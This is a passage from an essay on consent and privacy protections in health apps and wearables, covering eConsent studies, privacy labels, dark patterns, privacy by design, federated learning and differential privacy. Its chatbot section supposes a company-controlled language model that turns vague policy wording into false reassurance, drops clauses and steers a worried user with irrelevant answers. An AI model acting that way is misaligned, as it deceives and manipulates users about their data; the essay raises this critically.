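One of the stricter processes belonged to mPower, a study of Parkinson's disease run by the non-profit Sage Bionetworks. Doerr, Truong and colleagues (2017), in *Formative Evaluation of Participant Experience With Mobile eConsent*, and Bot, Suver and colleagues (2016), in *The mPower study, Parkinson disease mobile data collected using ResearchKit*, describe the steps:

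1. The user confirms that she is an adult, lives in the United States and is comfortable reading English.

2. She goes through a series of short screens with icons and animations, each on one topic, such as sensor data, privacy or withdrawal.

3. She chooses whether to share her data only with the study team and its partners or with qualified researchers worldwide.

4. She takes a five-question quiz. One wrong answer sends her back to the first screen, but she can try as often as she likes.

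5. She sees the long form, signs it with a finger, receives a copy by email and confirms her address.

In six months, 9,846 people completed this process. All of them eventually answered every quiz question correctly, yet some still misunderstood the study. Doerr and colleagues analysed 3,875 relevant comments that participants typed when the app asked how to improve it. One person wondered whether the exercises worked against Parkinson's disease, although the app only tracked symptoms. Another planned to take a couple of months off "if that's permissible", although two of the five quiz questions covered the right to limit or stop taking part. Others did not know why the app recorded their location. Healthy people could join as a comparison group, and about half of those who left relevant comments raised questions or concerns about their role.

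The comments cannot show how common each mistake was, because only 17% of participants left a relevant one. But those who did were better educated than participants overall, so the confusion was probably not limited to weak readers. People given unlimited attempts at a short quiz may also find the right answers by elimination.

A stricter quiz would turn more people away. Radin, Steinhubl and colleagues (2018), in *The Healthy Pregnancy Research Program*, counted how many people remained at each stage of a ResearchKit study inside WebMD's pregnancy app:

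| Stage | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Said that they met the entry criteria | 9,438 |
| Reached the first quiz question | 6,558 |
| Passed the quiz | 3,777 |
| Finished the sharing choices and registration, and were adults | 2,058 |

Almost a third of the eligible people left before the quiz. Another 2,186 failed it and had to go back through all the screens, though some may have passed later. The consent process did not fail in all these cases. Some people were only trying out the app, and others may have read about the study and decided against it, as consent should allow. But anyone who gave up because one mistake sent them back to the start did not make a decision about the study. Radin and colleagues suggest explaining the mistake rather than making people start again, which also fits the evidence for quizzes with feedback.

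They also found that only 0.4% to 3.8% of people opened the "learn more" pages, depending on the topic. The pages on risks, privacy and future research drew the most interest. So most people will learn only what is in the top layer of a layered notice. If Petra's company puts model training under "learn more", it should assume that she won't see it.

Completion rates from other studies don't measure understanding, and they vary widely, partly because researchers start counting at different points. *The FDA MyStudies app* describes a pilot study in which researchers wrote to 1,071 pregnant women. Of these, 119 downloaded the app and 64 consented in it, which is 6% of those invited but 54% of those who downloaded it. *Design and Preliminary Findings From a New Electronic Cohort* reports that 78% of the people who registered for Health eHeart, an online heart study, completed the consent process.

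### How much people read when nobody tests them

People who join a research study have some interest in it, whereas people setting up an ordinary app mostly want to use it. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 people to sign up for NameDrop, a social network that did not exist. Its privacy policy would have taken about half an hour to read, and 74% skipped it by choosing a "quick join" option. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on it. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Under the terms, NameDrop would share data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and users would hand over their first-born child as payment. 93% of participants agreed to the terms, and 98% missed these clauses.

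The few who declined had spent longer reading, about 90 seconds longer for the terms. Reading may have put them off, or they may have been warier to begin with.

*Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people understood a privacy policy and whether a better layout would help. The researchers asked 293 parents of young children to decide whether their child could use a learning website. The website was not a health app, but its policy concerned sensitive data about a vulnerable person. The researchers randomly assigned each parent to one of six versions of the policy, then gave everyone a six-question quiz to answer from memory. Parents needed five correct answers to pass.

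Parents who saw plain text spent a median of 10 seconds on it, and 17% passed. Those who also had to watch slides summarising the main points, for at least five seconds each, spent a median of 70 seconds, and 42% passed. The difference between these two groups was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making many comparisons. Discouragingly, most parents failed even with the slides. In three of the groups, parents who failed could review the material again and retry. Of the 113 who needed a second attempt, only 29 passed it.

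In three groups, parents could consent whatever their score, and 107 of the 110 who failed did so. Ma and colleagues rightly conclude that a click can record agreement without understanding. But their percentages imply that 31 of the 32 parents who passed in those groups also consented, so parents who understood the policy consented at almost the same rate as those who failed. Perhaps nearly everyone found the terms acceptable, or perhaps the decision did not feel real because no child was going to use the site. If the first explanation is correct, better understanding would have made these parents' consent more informed but changed few of their decisions.

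Parents were poor judges of their own understanding. In the plain-text group, about 82% of answers agreed with statements that the parent had fully read the policy or understood its terms. Xiao, Wu and Jo (2026) found a similar mismatch in *Designing for Understanding*. They tracked the eye movements of 48 people, mostly students, as they read a social media policy laid out as continuous text, collapsible sections, or collapsible sections with one-line previews. Readers were most satisfied with the collapsible sections without previews, but they also jumped around and skipped the most in that layout. People reported reading with similar care in every layout. On average, they answered 63% of the knowledge questions correctly, with no significant difference between layouts, although groups of about 16 are too small to rule out a difference.

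### Health app policies and privacy labels

Health apps give people little reason to read more. *Privacy policies for FDA-authorized or FDA-recognized digital therapeutics* (Kim and Moon, 2026) examined 36 policies for software that treats a medical condition, which is among the more closely regulated kinds of health app. The average reading level was grade 16.4, roughly that of someone finishing a four-year university degree, and every policy was above the grade 8 benchmark. Few had a summary or internal links. A score of 16 is a bad sign, although reading-level formulas mostly measure word and sentence length, so a policy could score well and still be too vague to be useful.

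One remedy is a short standard label, such as the Data Safety section in Google's app store, which lists what an app collects and why, based on what its developer reports. *Are Bite-Size Data Safety Details a Healthy Diet* (Frik, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested these labels with 855 American Android users. Each person read the store description of one of ten telehealth apps, which connect patients with doctors or therapists, and answered questions about what the app did with data. They then read the label and answered again. The researchers compared the answers with recordings of the apps' network traffic.

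The share of people who were highly confident that they understood the app's practices rose from 21% to 45%. Their accuracy improved on some points and got worse on others:

| What the app did | Wrongly thought it did not, before the label | After the label |
|---|---|---|
| Used data for analytics | 40% | 22% |
| Collected financial information | 33% | 21% |
| Collected location | 27% | 20% |
| Collected health information | 10% | 17% |
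| Collected insurance information | 14% | 23% |

Most importantly, the label did not help people anticipate data sharing with outside advertising or analytics companies. When an app shared data this way, between 59% and 68% of people did not expect it, with or without the label. So the label mainly made people feel better informed. Nobody answered the questions twice without seeing a label, so some of the change may come from thinking about the questions again. Participants also had to stay on each page for at least 90 seconds, far longer than most people would in a real app store.

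### Buttons and defaults

Some screens weaken consent further by steering the user's choice, which designers call a dark pattern or deceptive design. Suppose Petra's watch app shows a large green "Accept all" button above a small grey link to "Manage settings". Behind the link are six switches, all on, and a warning that turning them off "may limit your experience". She can refuse, but she has to make seven more taps and ignore the warning.

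Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's "quick join" option is a milder example. In ProMarket, Obar argues that service providers share the blame for unread policies because such buttons help people get past them quickly. His point is fair, but the button can't fully explain why policies go unread, given how little time people spent on the terms of service.

Screen design probably has more influence over which option people choose, and whether they choose at all. The mPower app had no default for data sharing, so everyone had to pick an option before they could join, and 9,520 people picked worldwide sharing. Radin and colleagues report that 73% of their participants shared data with outside researchers, compared with 67% to 78% in similar ResearchKit studies. In contrast, most participants in the Australian carrier-screening study skipped its detailed sharing choices, which were on an optional page. These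 studies differed in many other ways, so they are at most weak evidence that design affected people's choices. Still, a required question with no preselected answer ensures that people make a decision, rather than just leaving a default in place.

Commercial health apps have less reason to be neutral. According to ConsumerAffairs' *A new study exposes the tricks*, the Mozilla Foundation read the privacy policies of 65 mental and reproductive health apps in 2023 and concluded that some developers may ignore, assume or even coerce consent. Mozilla reviewed documents, so it could not measure how many users the apps misled. Washington's My Health My Data Act does not count agreement obtained through deceptive design as consent.

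The exact line between persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw, but companies can test a consent screen by showing half of new users a version with the colours and positions of "accept" and "refuse" swapped. If many more people refuse on the swapped version, the design of the original was leading people to accept. Companies already run experiments like this to find the version that most people accept.

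### A chatbot that explains the consent screen

A chatbot built on a language model could do some of the work of the missing staff. It could restate in plain words a policy written at a grade 16 reading level, answer Petra's questions at any hour and explain a point as many times as she needs. It could also ask her to say in her own words who will receive her data and correct any specific mistake, which used to require a person.

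People seem to want someone they can ask questions. In mPower, 319 participants typed questions about the study into the feedback box, although the app listed a phone number and an email address. About a dozen comments included names or contact details, as if a researcher were reading them. In *Bridging the Privacy Gap*, Pindus, Vital and colleagues (2025) gave 25 people with experience of digital health research the privacy policy of a popular wrist-worn activity monitor and asked them to design something better. The participants described feeling powerless, and one wrote of "stealing data with consent". One group sketched a consent tool that would let people choose between audio, video and a chatbot, set their preferences for current and future uses, and confirm their understanding in short tests. The sketch came from a four-hour workshop, so it is evidence of what people want but doesn't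 show whether such a tool would work.

The obvious danger is a wrong answer. If the policy allows the company to share data "with partners to improve our services", and Petra asks whether advertisers will see her cycle dates, an accurate reply would be that the policy may permit this and does not name the partners. A language model could easily turn the vague sentence into a reassuring "no". Omissions are harder to notice. A summary that drops the clause on model training is shorter and easier to read, so it would get a better readability score than one that kept it. Anyone who tests such a tool has to compare its answers with what the company actually does with data, because the policy itself may be misleading, even if the tool summarizes it faithfully.

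Even correct explanations may leave people too sure of themselves, as the privacy labels did. A chatbot that waits for questions will also not help people who never ask any, and judging by the figures for "learn more" pages, that is nearly everyone. The chatbot would have to start the conversation, for instance by asking Petra one question about each use of her data that she might not expect.

A more serious objection is that the company that wants the data controls the chatbot. A human recruiter can have the same conflict of interest, but in a research study an ethics committee reviews the consent materials. A company can write the chatbot's instructions itself and keep whichever version gets the most people to agree. A chatbot can also tailor its replies to Petra's worries, which a fixed screen can't do. If she says she is nervous about advertisers, it can talk about encryption, which has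 nothing to do with whether the company will sell her data. The company could reduce this risk by forbidding the chatbot to recommend an answer or to reopen the subject after a refusal. It would be better still if an independent body supplied the chatbot or could inspect its conversations.

Responsibility for the chatbot's explanations also needs to be settled in advance. If the chatbot tells Petra that her data will stay on her phone but the policy contradicts this, it is unclear what she has agreed to. Under the GDPR, the company must be able to prove that she gave informed consent, so it could hardly rely on her tap while denying responsibility for the explanation that led to it. It would need to keep the conversation as evidence, but if Petra mentioned a miscarriage while asking her question, that record would itself be health data that needs protection.

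A chatbot should explain consent but not collect it. "Sounds good" at the end of a friendly exchange might refer to the sleep advice, the data sharing or both, but EU law requires an express statement of consent for health data. A separate screen with fixed wording and equally prominent buttons would leave less doubt about what Petra chose.

### Teenagers, dementia and mental distress

Someone taking consent face to face can notice that a person is fourteen, confused or crying, but an app mostly relies on what people enter. In the pregnancy study, 46 people got through the quiz and registration before a survey showed that they were under 18.

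In the EU, a company that relies on consent to offer an online service directly to a child under 16 needs a parent's authorisation. Member states can lower that age to as low as 13. US law requires parental consent for children under 13 if the service targets children or the company knows their age. These rules protect children from some bad agreements, but a fifteen-year-old who wants help with an eating disorder may avoid an app that will tell her parents. A recital to the GDPR says that preventive and counselling services offered directly to a child should not need parental consent.

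Children still need an explanation when a parent gives permission. FeverPrints, one of the research apps that Moore and colleagues reviewed, required an adult to go through the consent process and asked whom they were enrolling, but the wording stayed the same when the participant was a child. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Mobile Phone Apps for Child Mental Health* covers 27 apps, only four of them designed specifically for children. The apps' content had an average reading level of grade 6.6, compared with 9.9 for their app store descriptions. Many children could therefore use such an app more easily than they could read its description. Older teenagers may need less help, judging by the scores in *Short-Form Video Informed Consent Compared With Written Consent*.

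People with dementia may lose the ability to decide while an app is still collecting their data. People with mild impairment can often consent if someone helps them. In *Mobility-Based Smartphone Digital Phenotypes for Unobtrusively Capturing Everyday Cognition*, staff explained a four-week phone-tracking study to 37 older adults, who then averaged 97% on a ten-question quiz. Scores did not differ significantly by cognitive status, though people with more education scored higher. Five participants still thought the app would improve their thinking. The group was small and the quiz may have been easy, but the result is a good reason not to exclude people because of a diagnosis. Because staff explained the study, the result is weak evidence of how well participants would have understood it on their own.

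*Unresolved ethical questions of mHealth apps for Alzheimer’s disease prevention* (Korecky and Schicktanz, 2025) examines four dementia apps and argues that companies should give people with mild impairment extra support. One app, BrainTest, offers an at-home memory test and advertises that "nobody will know you're taking a brain test". That privacy may attract people who are afraid to see a doctor, but it also means nobody will notice if they misunderstand the terms or the result. To close an account, users have to contact the support team, which can be hard for someone with a failing memory. Lumosity, a brain-training app in the same study, lets users delete their account and data with one click.

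In later stages, a legally authorised representative usually decides, but not everyone has one. A daughter who taps "agree" on her father's phone may have no legal authority to consent for him, and the app cannot detect who tapped. People can also write down their wishes while they are still able to decide. Korecky and Schicktanz note a dispute about whether those wishes should still bind someone whose preferences, and perhaps identity, have changed. For data sharing, a cautious rule would be to let an earlier refusal stand, and to stop collecting data if the person now seems distressed by the device, regardless of what they signed.

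People in mental distress can usually still consent, but they may see the consent screen as an obstacle to getting help. Several participants in *Meaningful digital consent*, a study of privacy notices for mental health apps, considered reading the notices a waste of time. Participants also judged an app's trustworthiness by cues such as its provider's reputation, size and reviews. BetterHelp was large and well known, but its clients would not have learned from those cues what it sent to Facebook.

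An app could try to detect a crisis from how someone types, but it would then be inferring something new and very sensitive about a person who had not yet agreed to anything. Asking for less at the start would be simpler. Someone who opens a therapy app at two in the morning needs to know who will read what she writes and what to do in an emergency. The company can ask about research and model training a few weeks later, when she is calmer and knows she can refuse and still have her next session.

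## What can privacy by design protect without relying on consent?

Privacy by design means building limits on data collection, access and use into the product itself, which can protect even people who never read the consent screen. If Petra's sleep data never leave her phone, the company cannot sell them, whatever she agreed to. Design can prevent many such harms, but no technique protects against everything, and the company that builds in a limit can usually remove it in a later software update.

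### Seven principles and a legal duty

Cavoukian, in *Privacy by Design*, set out seven principles while serving as privacy commissioner of Ontario, Canada:

1. Prevent privacy problems instead of repairing them afterwards.
2. Make privacy the default, so that people who do nothing still have it.
3. Build privacy into the system rather than adding it later.
4. Keep the product fully functional, and don't assume that privacy must come at the expense of other goals.
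5. Keep data secure from collection to destruction.
6. Be open about how the system works, so that outsiders can check it.
7. Put users' interests first, with strong defaults, clear notices and usable options.

Private defaults most help people who skip the consent screen. But Cavoukian did not intend design to replace consent, and lists free and specific consent among the ways to respect users. Cavoukian's claim about full functionality, that trade-offs are often unnecessary, is the most doubtful because some of the techniques below make products less accurate.

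In 2012 the FTC made privacy by design one of its three recommended practices for protecting privacy online, as Cavoukian notes. The EU went further and made it a legal duty in Article 25 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). Bygrave's *Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2017) describes this duty as a requirement to build core data-protection principles into the design and development of systems.

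The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. It applies when the controller plans a system and while the system runs. By default, the controller may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This limit applies to how much data it collects, what it does with them, how long it keeps them and who can see them. For example, Petra's app may not publish her cycle dates to other users unless she chooses to share them.

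Article 25 gives companies a lot of discretion. It lets them take account of cost, risk and the available technology, and the only technique it names is pseudonymisation. The company also chooses the purpose, which determines what data is "necessary". If one of its purposes is "improving our models", it can argue that it needs years of Petra's heart-rate records. Because this is health data, the company would normally still need her explicit consent, so her protection would again depend on a consent screen.

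### Mapping the watch's data and the threats to them

Engineers applying these ideas usually start with a data-flow diagram. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026) lists the diagram's four elements: processes (any running code), data stores, external entities (such as people or outside systems), and the flows that connect them.

For Petra's watch, the processes are the software on the watch, the phone and the company's server. The phone and the server each have a data store. The main flows run from watch to phone to server, and on to third parties. If the app contains an advertising firm's software, as Flo's did, another flow runs straight from the phone to that firm. This flow is easy to miss because the data never pass through the company's server.

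The engineer then looks for threats to each flow, for example with LINDDUN, the framework behind the audit of 10,000 Android apps. Deng and colleagues introduced it in 2011, and its name comes from the initials of seven types of threat. The definitions in this table follow Myers and colleagues, and the examples apply them to Petra:

| Threat | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Connecting data or actions to learn more about someone | An advertising firm connects her use of the period tracker with her shopping |
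| Identifying | Learning who someone is | Night-time locations reveal her home address |
| Non-repudiation | Being able to attribute a claim to someone | A log proves that she entered a positive pregnancy test |
| Detecting | Deducing someone's involvement by observation | Somebody on the same Wi-Fi network sees her phone contact a fertility service |
| Data disclosure | Collecting, storing, processing or sharing too much | The app uploads her contacts |
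| Unawareness and unintervenability | Failing to inform people or let them act | She cannot find out how to delete old records |
| Non-compliance | Departing from law or good practice | The company keeps her data after she withdraws consent |

LINDDUN also has a "threat tree" for each type of threat, which breaks it down into more specific causes (*The Right Tool for the Job*, 2026). *Question 2*, from the US standards agency NIST's work on genomic data, shows how an analyst uses these trees. In the first of nine flows, a clerk hands a biological sample to a laboratory technician. The analysts rule out six of the seven threats. For instance, identification is not a problem because the laboratory has to know whose sample it is at this stage. But linking remains a threat, because if people know that the technician studies a particular disease, the delivery itself may connect the sample to that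 disease. Petra could likewise be linked to infertility if her phone contacted a server that the hospital used only for infertility research, even if no outsider could read the message.

LINDDUN takes time and expertise to apply, according to *PILLAR* (2024), though a lighter version called LINDDUN GO exists. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (2026) says that LINDDUN's developers did not have generative AI in mind. If Petra's app includes a chatbot, the engineer will need to add threats that the standard list does not fully cover.

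### Five design choices for Petra's watch

Collecting less data removes the most threats. The sleep and cycle advice needs pulse, movement and period dates, but not location or contacts, so the app should not request those. Some products do need location, but not all the time. *Ethics of Wearable-Based Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Detection* (Eversdijk, Habibović and colleagues, 2024) describes a device that monitors the wearer for signs of cardiac arrest. When it detects them, it sounds an alarm that the wearer can cancel. It sends a location to emergency services only if the wearer does not respond. Constant tracking might help to predict cardiac arrests, so the developers have to decide whether the device is for detection or prediction before they can know how much data it needs.

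Next, the engineer decides where to process the data. A watch that records a pulse reading every second produces 28,800 readings in an eight-hour night. The watch or phone can reduce these to a few numbers, such as hours slept and times awake, and the server may not need to receive even those.

The app should limit how long it stores data. The phone could delete the second-by-second readings after a week, which would give Petra time to correct a night when the watch recorded reading in bed as sleep. It could keep the nightly summaries until she removes them. The same limits should apply to any backup on the server.

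Encryption protects Petra from the company only if the company does not hold the keys. With end-to-end encryption, her devices hold them, and the company stores a backup that it cannot read, sell or train on. But if she loses both her phone and her recovery key, the company cannot restore her records. More common forms of encryption protect data on the way to the server but let the company read it on arrival. *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots* (2025) reports that the apps it examined encrypted their traffic but also connected to many third-party services, including advertising trackers.

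The app should keep hospital sharing, model training and any public profile off until Petra turns them on. If she joins the hospital's study, the app can limit what it sends to the nights and measurements the study needs. Leaving the advertising firm's software out of the app protects her better than a switch that turns it off, because a bug or an update can turn it back on.

### What audits of wearables found

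Doherty, Baldwin and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy in consumer wearable technologies*, graded the privacy policies of 17 manufacturers on 24 criteria. Seven received a "high risk" grade for privacy by default, and four for collecting more data than the minimum. Reporting on data requests from governments and other third parties was the worst area, with 13 high-risk grades. On a scale from 24 (lowest risk) to 72, Google had the best total score with 33 and Xiaomi the worst with 60.

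These grades apply to policies rather than products, so a careful company with a vague policy can score badly, and a company that collects a lot of data can score well by explaining it clearly. Doherty and colleagues also graded only the global policies, not the regional additions, so users in the EU may have better terms than those graded.

Tests of apps and devices provide more direct evidence. Welzel and colleagues cite a comparison of 13 providers in which only one let people change how long their phone stored the data, and the shortest option was a year. None of the connected apps could work completely offline. *What You Code Is What We Prove* (2025) describes a blood-pressure monitor that sent its readings over Bluetooth without encryption, so anyone nearby could intercept them. An attacker could also fake the readings.

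*Expecting (Targeted Ads)?* (2026) examined what 20 fertility apps sent to advertising networks, using a test setup that could read the encrypted traffic. Five apps sent enough data for the networks to infer broadly how a person was using the app. This reveals less than period dates would, but the fact that someone has started using a pregnancy feature still reveals a good deal.

The Apple Watch shows why it helps to look at both policies and devices. Apple's policy had the second-highest number of low-risk grades in Doherty and colleagues' audit. *WatchWitch* (Rollshausen, Hollick and Heinrich, 2025) describes how researchers reverse-engineered the watch's wireless connections. They found that the watch sends its data to the iPhone through an encrypted tunnel, but also found several security flaws. They reported two in November 2023. Apple fixed one the following March and decided not to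 fix the other, which it considers impossible to exploit. The researchers reported a third in May 2024 and were still waiting for a fix when they wrote the paper.

Apple says it encrypts health data end to end, even when people share them through iCloud, its online storage service. Rollshausen and colleagues point out that users still have to trust Apple to keep doing so in future updates. Their Android app keeps the Apple Watch's health data on the phone and gives the user a firewall to control the watch's connections. The app is a prototype, but it shows that some of these protections do not have to depend on the manufacturer.

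### Processing on the device

If the watch or phone does the calculations, Petra can get her advice without sending her readings to anyone. This used to restrict developers to simple programs, but many useful models can now run on these devices. *HARENA* (2026) measured how long different models took to classify two seconds of movement on a smartwatch. On one dataset, times ranged from about 5 milliseconds for a simple model to 1.2 seconds for a large neural network. Even the slowest could keep up in principle, but it would be running more than half the time, which would use a lot of battery.

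Small language models can also run locally. *HealthSLM-Bench* (2025) tested several on wearable health tasks and ran the best ones on phones. *PocketTSLM* (2026) describes a model with about one billion parameters that interprets health measurements on a phone without transmitting them while it runs. *HiMe* (2026) presents a health assistant that people can host themselves, and tests it with 22 models, 19 of which ran locally. The largest local model had 35 billion parameters, far too many to run on a watch.

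Local processing protects Petra from the company's staff and contractors and from anyone who breaks into its servers, but not from someone who can unlock her phone, such as a controlling partner. Rollshausen and colleagues note that period-tracking apps on people's phones have already served as evidence in prosecutions for unlawful abortion in the UK. Other apps may also get access to the data. Apple's HealthKit, for example, lets people share health records with third-party apps, some of which have leaked them on a large scale.

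The results can be sensitive too. If the phone works out that Petra may be pregnant and then loads an advertisement for prenatal vitamins from an outside server, the request reveals that conclusion even though her cycle dates never left the phone. So the engineer has to check both where the app computes each result and what it does with the result.

Another drawback is that the company learns less about its own mistakes. *PocketTSLM* points out that without central records, developers need another way to notice when a model's performance declines. If the sleep score were badly wrong for night-shift workers, the company might not find out unless those workers complained or agreed to send reports. The paper also warns that local processing does not remove legal obligations, which depend on factors such as logging, exports and what happens to the data later.

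### Federated learning

On-device processing lets Petra use a model but does not explain how the company can improve it. Federated learning trains a shared model from updates computed on users' devices, so that the raw data stay there. *Quantifying energy and accuracy trade-offs of federated learning on wearable health devices* describes the basic exchange. For a sleep model, one round would go like this:

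1. The server sends the current model to a group of phones. Suppose that one of its parameters is how far a person's pulse must fall before the app counts her as asleep, currently 10 beats per minute.

2. Each phone trains the model on its owner's records. Petra's phone has 30 nights and changes the value to 14. Another phone with 30 nights arrives at 11, and a third with 60 nights arrives at 8.

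3. The phones send back their new values, or the changes from the old one, but not the records.

4. The server averages the values, giving more weight to phones with more data: (30 × 14 + 30 × 11 + 60 × 8) / 120 = 10.25.

5. The server sends out the new model and the next round begins.

Real models have thousands or millions of parameters and need many rounds of training. The company gets a model trained across all the phones without ever holding a database of everyone's nightly data.

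But the updates can still reveal the data behind them. In the example, they show that Petra's pulse falls further than other people's when she sleeps. In some cases the server can recover her exact readings. Suppose a model predicts how rested she will feel by multiplying her pulse by one parameter and her movement score by another, then adding a constant. One night her pulse is 58, her movement score is 12, and the prediction is 0.5 too high. In standard training, the gradient, which determines how to adjust each parameter, is the error times the matching input. Her phone would therefore send 0.5 × 58 = 29 for pulse, 0.5 × 12 = 6 for movement and 0.5 for the constant. The server can divide the first two numbers by the third to recover 58 and 12.

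This is harder, but still possible, when an update combines many nights. In a gradient inversion attack, the attacker searches for data that would have produced the observed update. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, list three medical studies that tested defences against such attacks. *Seamless Human–Computer Interaction Enabled by Wearable Biointerfaces and Intelligent Systems* warns that keeping raw data on the device is not fully secure, because someone can analyse the uploaded parameters.

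Secure aggregation reduces this risk by hiding the individual updates. For instance, Petra's phone and another phone agree on a secret random number. Her phone adds the number to its update and the other phone subtracts it from its own, so neither update is meaningful alone but their sum is correct. The server then learns only the total. This works poorly if the group is tiny or if most of the phones in it belong to an attacker. The finished model may also memorise details of people's records, even if the phones hid their updates well.

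Federated learning often costs little accuracy, though results vary:

| Task | Central training | Federated training |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising emotions from heart signals | 53.2% | 54.0% |
| Classifying brain tumours from scans | 98.9% | 95.9% |
| The same, with differential privacy and secure aggregation | not applicable | 93.0% |

The heart-signal result comes from *Privacy-Preserving ECG-HRV Emotion Classification for Mood Swing Detection using Federated Learning* (2026). Central training did better on another of its datasets, but the model was wrong almost half the time with either method, so the small difference means little. The study used five small computers, each holding data from four or five people, which is far smaller than a network of a million watches. The tumour figures are from *A federated multimodal deep learning framework for brain tumor classification using MRI*.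 *Privacy-preserving federated prediction of health outcomes using multi-center survey data* found federated models about as good as central ones, and better than models each centre trained only on its own data.

Google introduced federated learning for its phone keyboard in 2017 and applied it to medical research in its Health Studies app, launched in 2020. *Closed-loop cognitive state control* notes that the method is harder to use on wearables because they have small batteries. The paper recommends combining it with on-device processing and differential privacy, because others can still infer some information from the updates.

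### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change what a computation reveals. *C-AAE* (2025) gives the standard definition. Take two datasets, D₁ and D₂, that are identical except for one record, and a computation M that includes some randomness. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs S,

P[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D₂) ∈ S].

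So if one record contains everything about Petra, adding or removing her data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. The designer chooses the number ε (epsilon). At ε = 0, her data would make no difference, and the result would be useless. A small ε gives strong privacy but requires a lot of random noise. The guarantee holds no matter what else an attacker knows, which is its main advantage over removing names.

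Randomised response adds noise to each person's answer, which can protect them while preserving the overall result. Suppose the company wants to know what share of its users take sleeping pills. Petra's phone secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, the phone reports her true answer. If it lands tails, the phone flips again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. So it reports the truth with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and the opposite with probability 1/4.

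A "yes" from Petra may mean that she takes sleeping pills, or the coin may have produced it. Someone who takes the pills is three times as likely to send a "yes" as someone who doesn't, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. *An empirical assessment of differential privacy in real-world observational data* (Mizani, Sheikh and Banerjee, 2025) reports that researchers commonly use this value.

The company can still work out the overall rate. If 20% of users take sleeping pills, the share of "yes" reports will be about 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.35. The company knows the odds of the coin flips, so it can recover the original rate by calculating (0.35 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.20.

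The noise makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 users, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, compared with 2.5 if everyone reported truthfully. With 100 users, it is about 19 points, almost as large as the rate itself. The company needs nearly six times as many people to match the precision of truthful answers. A firm with millions of customers has enough people for this, but a small study of a rare condition does not.

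Differential privacy guarantees less protection as ε increases. Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that Petra's records are in a dataset, then sees a differentially private result. The result can raise the odds from 1 to at most e^ε, which is a probability of e^ε / (1 + e^ε). That limit is 73% for ε = 1, 95% for ε = 3 and 99.97% for ε = 8. Actual attacks often achieve much less, but at ε = 8 the mathematical guarantee is weak, and any remaining protection depends on the attacker's limitations.

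*FedMamba-IoMT* notes that there is no consensus on an acceptable ε for machine learning in health care, and that recent studies use values from 0.1 to 10. One person's data can raise the probability of a result by up to about 11% when ε is 0.1, and up to about 22,000-fold when it is 10. Customers therefore can't tell how much protection a company's "differential privacy" offers unless the company discloses its ε.

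### How a privacy guarantee wears out

Mizani and colleagues explain that if a company publishes several results from the same data, the total privacy loss, measured by ε, is the sum of the individual losses. This is a serious problem for a watch that measures continuously. *Differentially Private Feature Release for Wireless Sensing* (2025) treats each six-second stretch of a breathing recording as a separate release. A two-minute recording has 20 of them, so at ε = 0.25 each, the total is 5. After an hour it would be 150. More refined accounting methods can give lower totals, but a designer still has to limit how often the system reports.

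The privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If a record is one night of sleep, ε = 1 limits what anyone can learn from that night. But Petra contributes 365 nights a year, and the guarantee for all of them together could be as weak as ε = 365. A health app should therefore limit ε per person over a stated period.

In randomised response, Petra's phone adds noise to her answer before sending it, so the company never receives a reliable one. In most health research, an institution collects the true data and adds noise only to the results it releases. People still have to trust the institution and its security, because the noise protects them only from those who see the results.

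Even a perfect privacy guarantee protects Petra only from what a result reveals because she took part. If a study shows that a certain change in pulse usually means pregnancy, anyone who has her pulse readings can apply that finding to her, even if she refused to join the study.

The US Census Bureau, which Mizani and colleagues mention, is the best-known official user of differential privacy. Apple, which makes wearables, published an overview in 2017 that included a health example. Phones report which types of health data people edit, but not the values, with ε = 2 and one report a day. By simple addition, ε reaches 60 after 30 days, although Apple says it removes the identifiers that would link one report to the next.

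### The accuracy lost to noise

To train a model with differential privacy, developers usually limit how much each record can change the model at each step and then add random noise. Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed 74 studies that used differential privacy in medical AI. They found that models often remained good enough for clinical use at an ε of about 10, particularly with medical images, but often lost substantial accuracy at about 1. Their examples include several with sensor data or measurements over time:

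| Data | Measure | No added noise | Strong privacy | Weaker privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain waves and other sensors | Accuracy | 99.3% | 98.7% (ε = 1) | not reported |
| Measurements over time | Accuracy | 88% | 75% (ε = 2) | 78% (ε = 10) |
| Sensor data | AUC | 59% | 56% (ε = 1) | not reported |
| Chest X-rays | Accuracy | 93% | 85% (ε = 1) | 91% (ε = 10) |

How much accuracy a model loses to privacy noise depends heavily on the task. A model that separates very different signals can tolerate noise, but one that relies on subtle differences may not. In *GraMFedDHAR* (2025), a system for recognising physiotherapy exercises failed at ε = 0.1 because the noise erased the fine details of movement. With less noise, at ε = 0.5, it still confused similar exercises, and at ε = 1 it confused only a few.

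Developers can keep a model accurate by accepting a weak privacy guarantee. *Class-Aware Adaptive Differential Privacy in Deep Learning for Sensor-Based Fall Detection* (2026) reports values of ε from 1.3 to 13.5, depending on the amount of noise. Its developers chose the setting with the least noise, where ε was 13.5. Their choice may be reasonable because a missed fall can be fatal, but the formal privacy guarantee at that level is close to meaningless.

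Differential privacy adds noise to protect individuals, and this reduces accuracy most for small groups. Mizani and colleagues tested its effect on a study of 22,165 people with asthma, of whom only 58 had chronic kidney disease. At ε = 5, the odds ratio for an asthma attack in this small group was 1.81, a moderate association. With more noise added to the same data (ε = 1.1), it was 5.32. Results for common characteristics, such as being over 60, were more stable.

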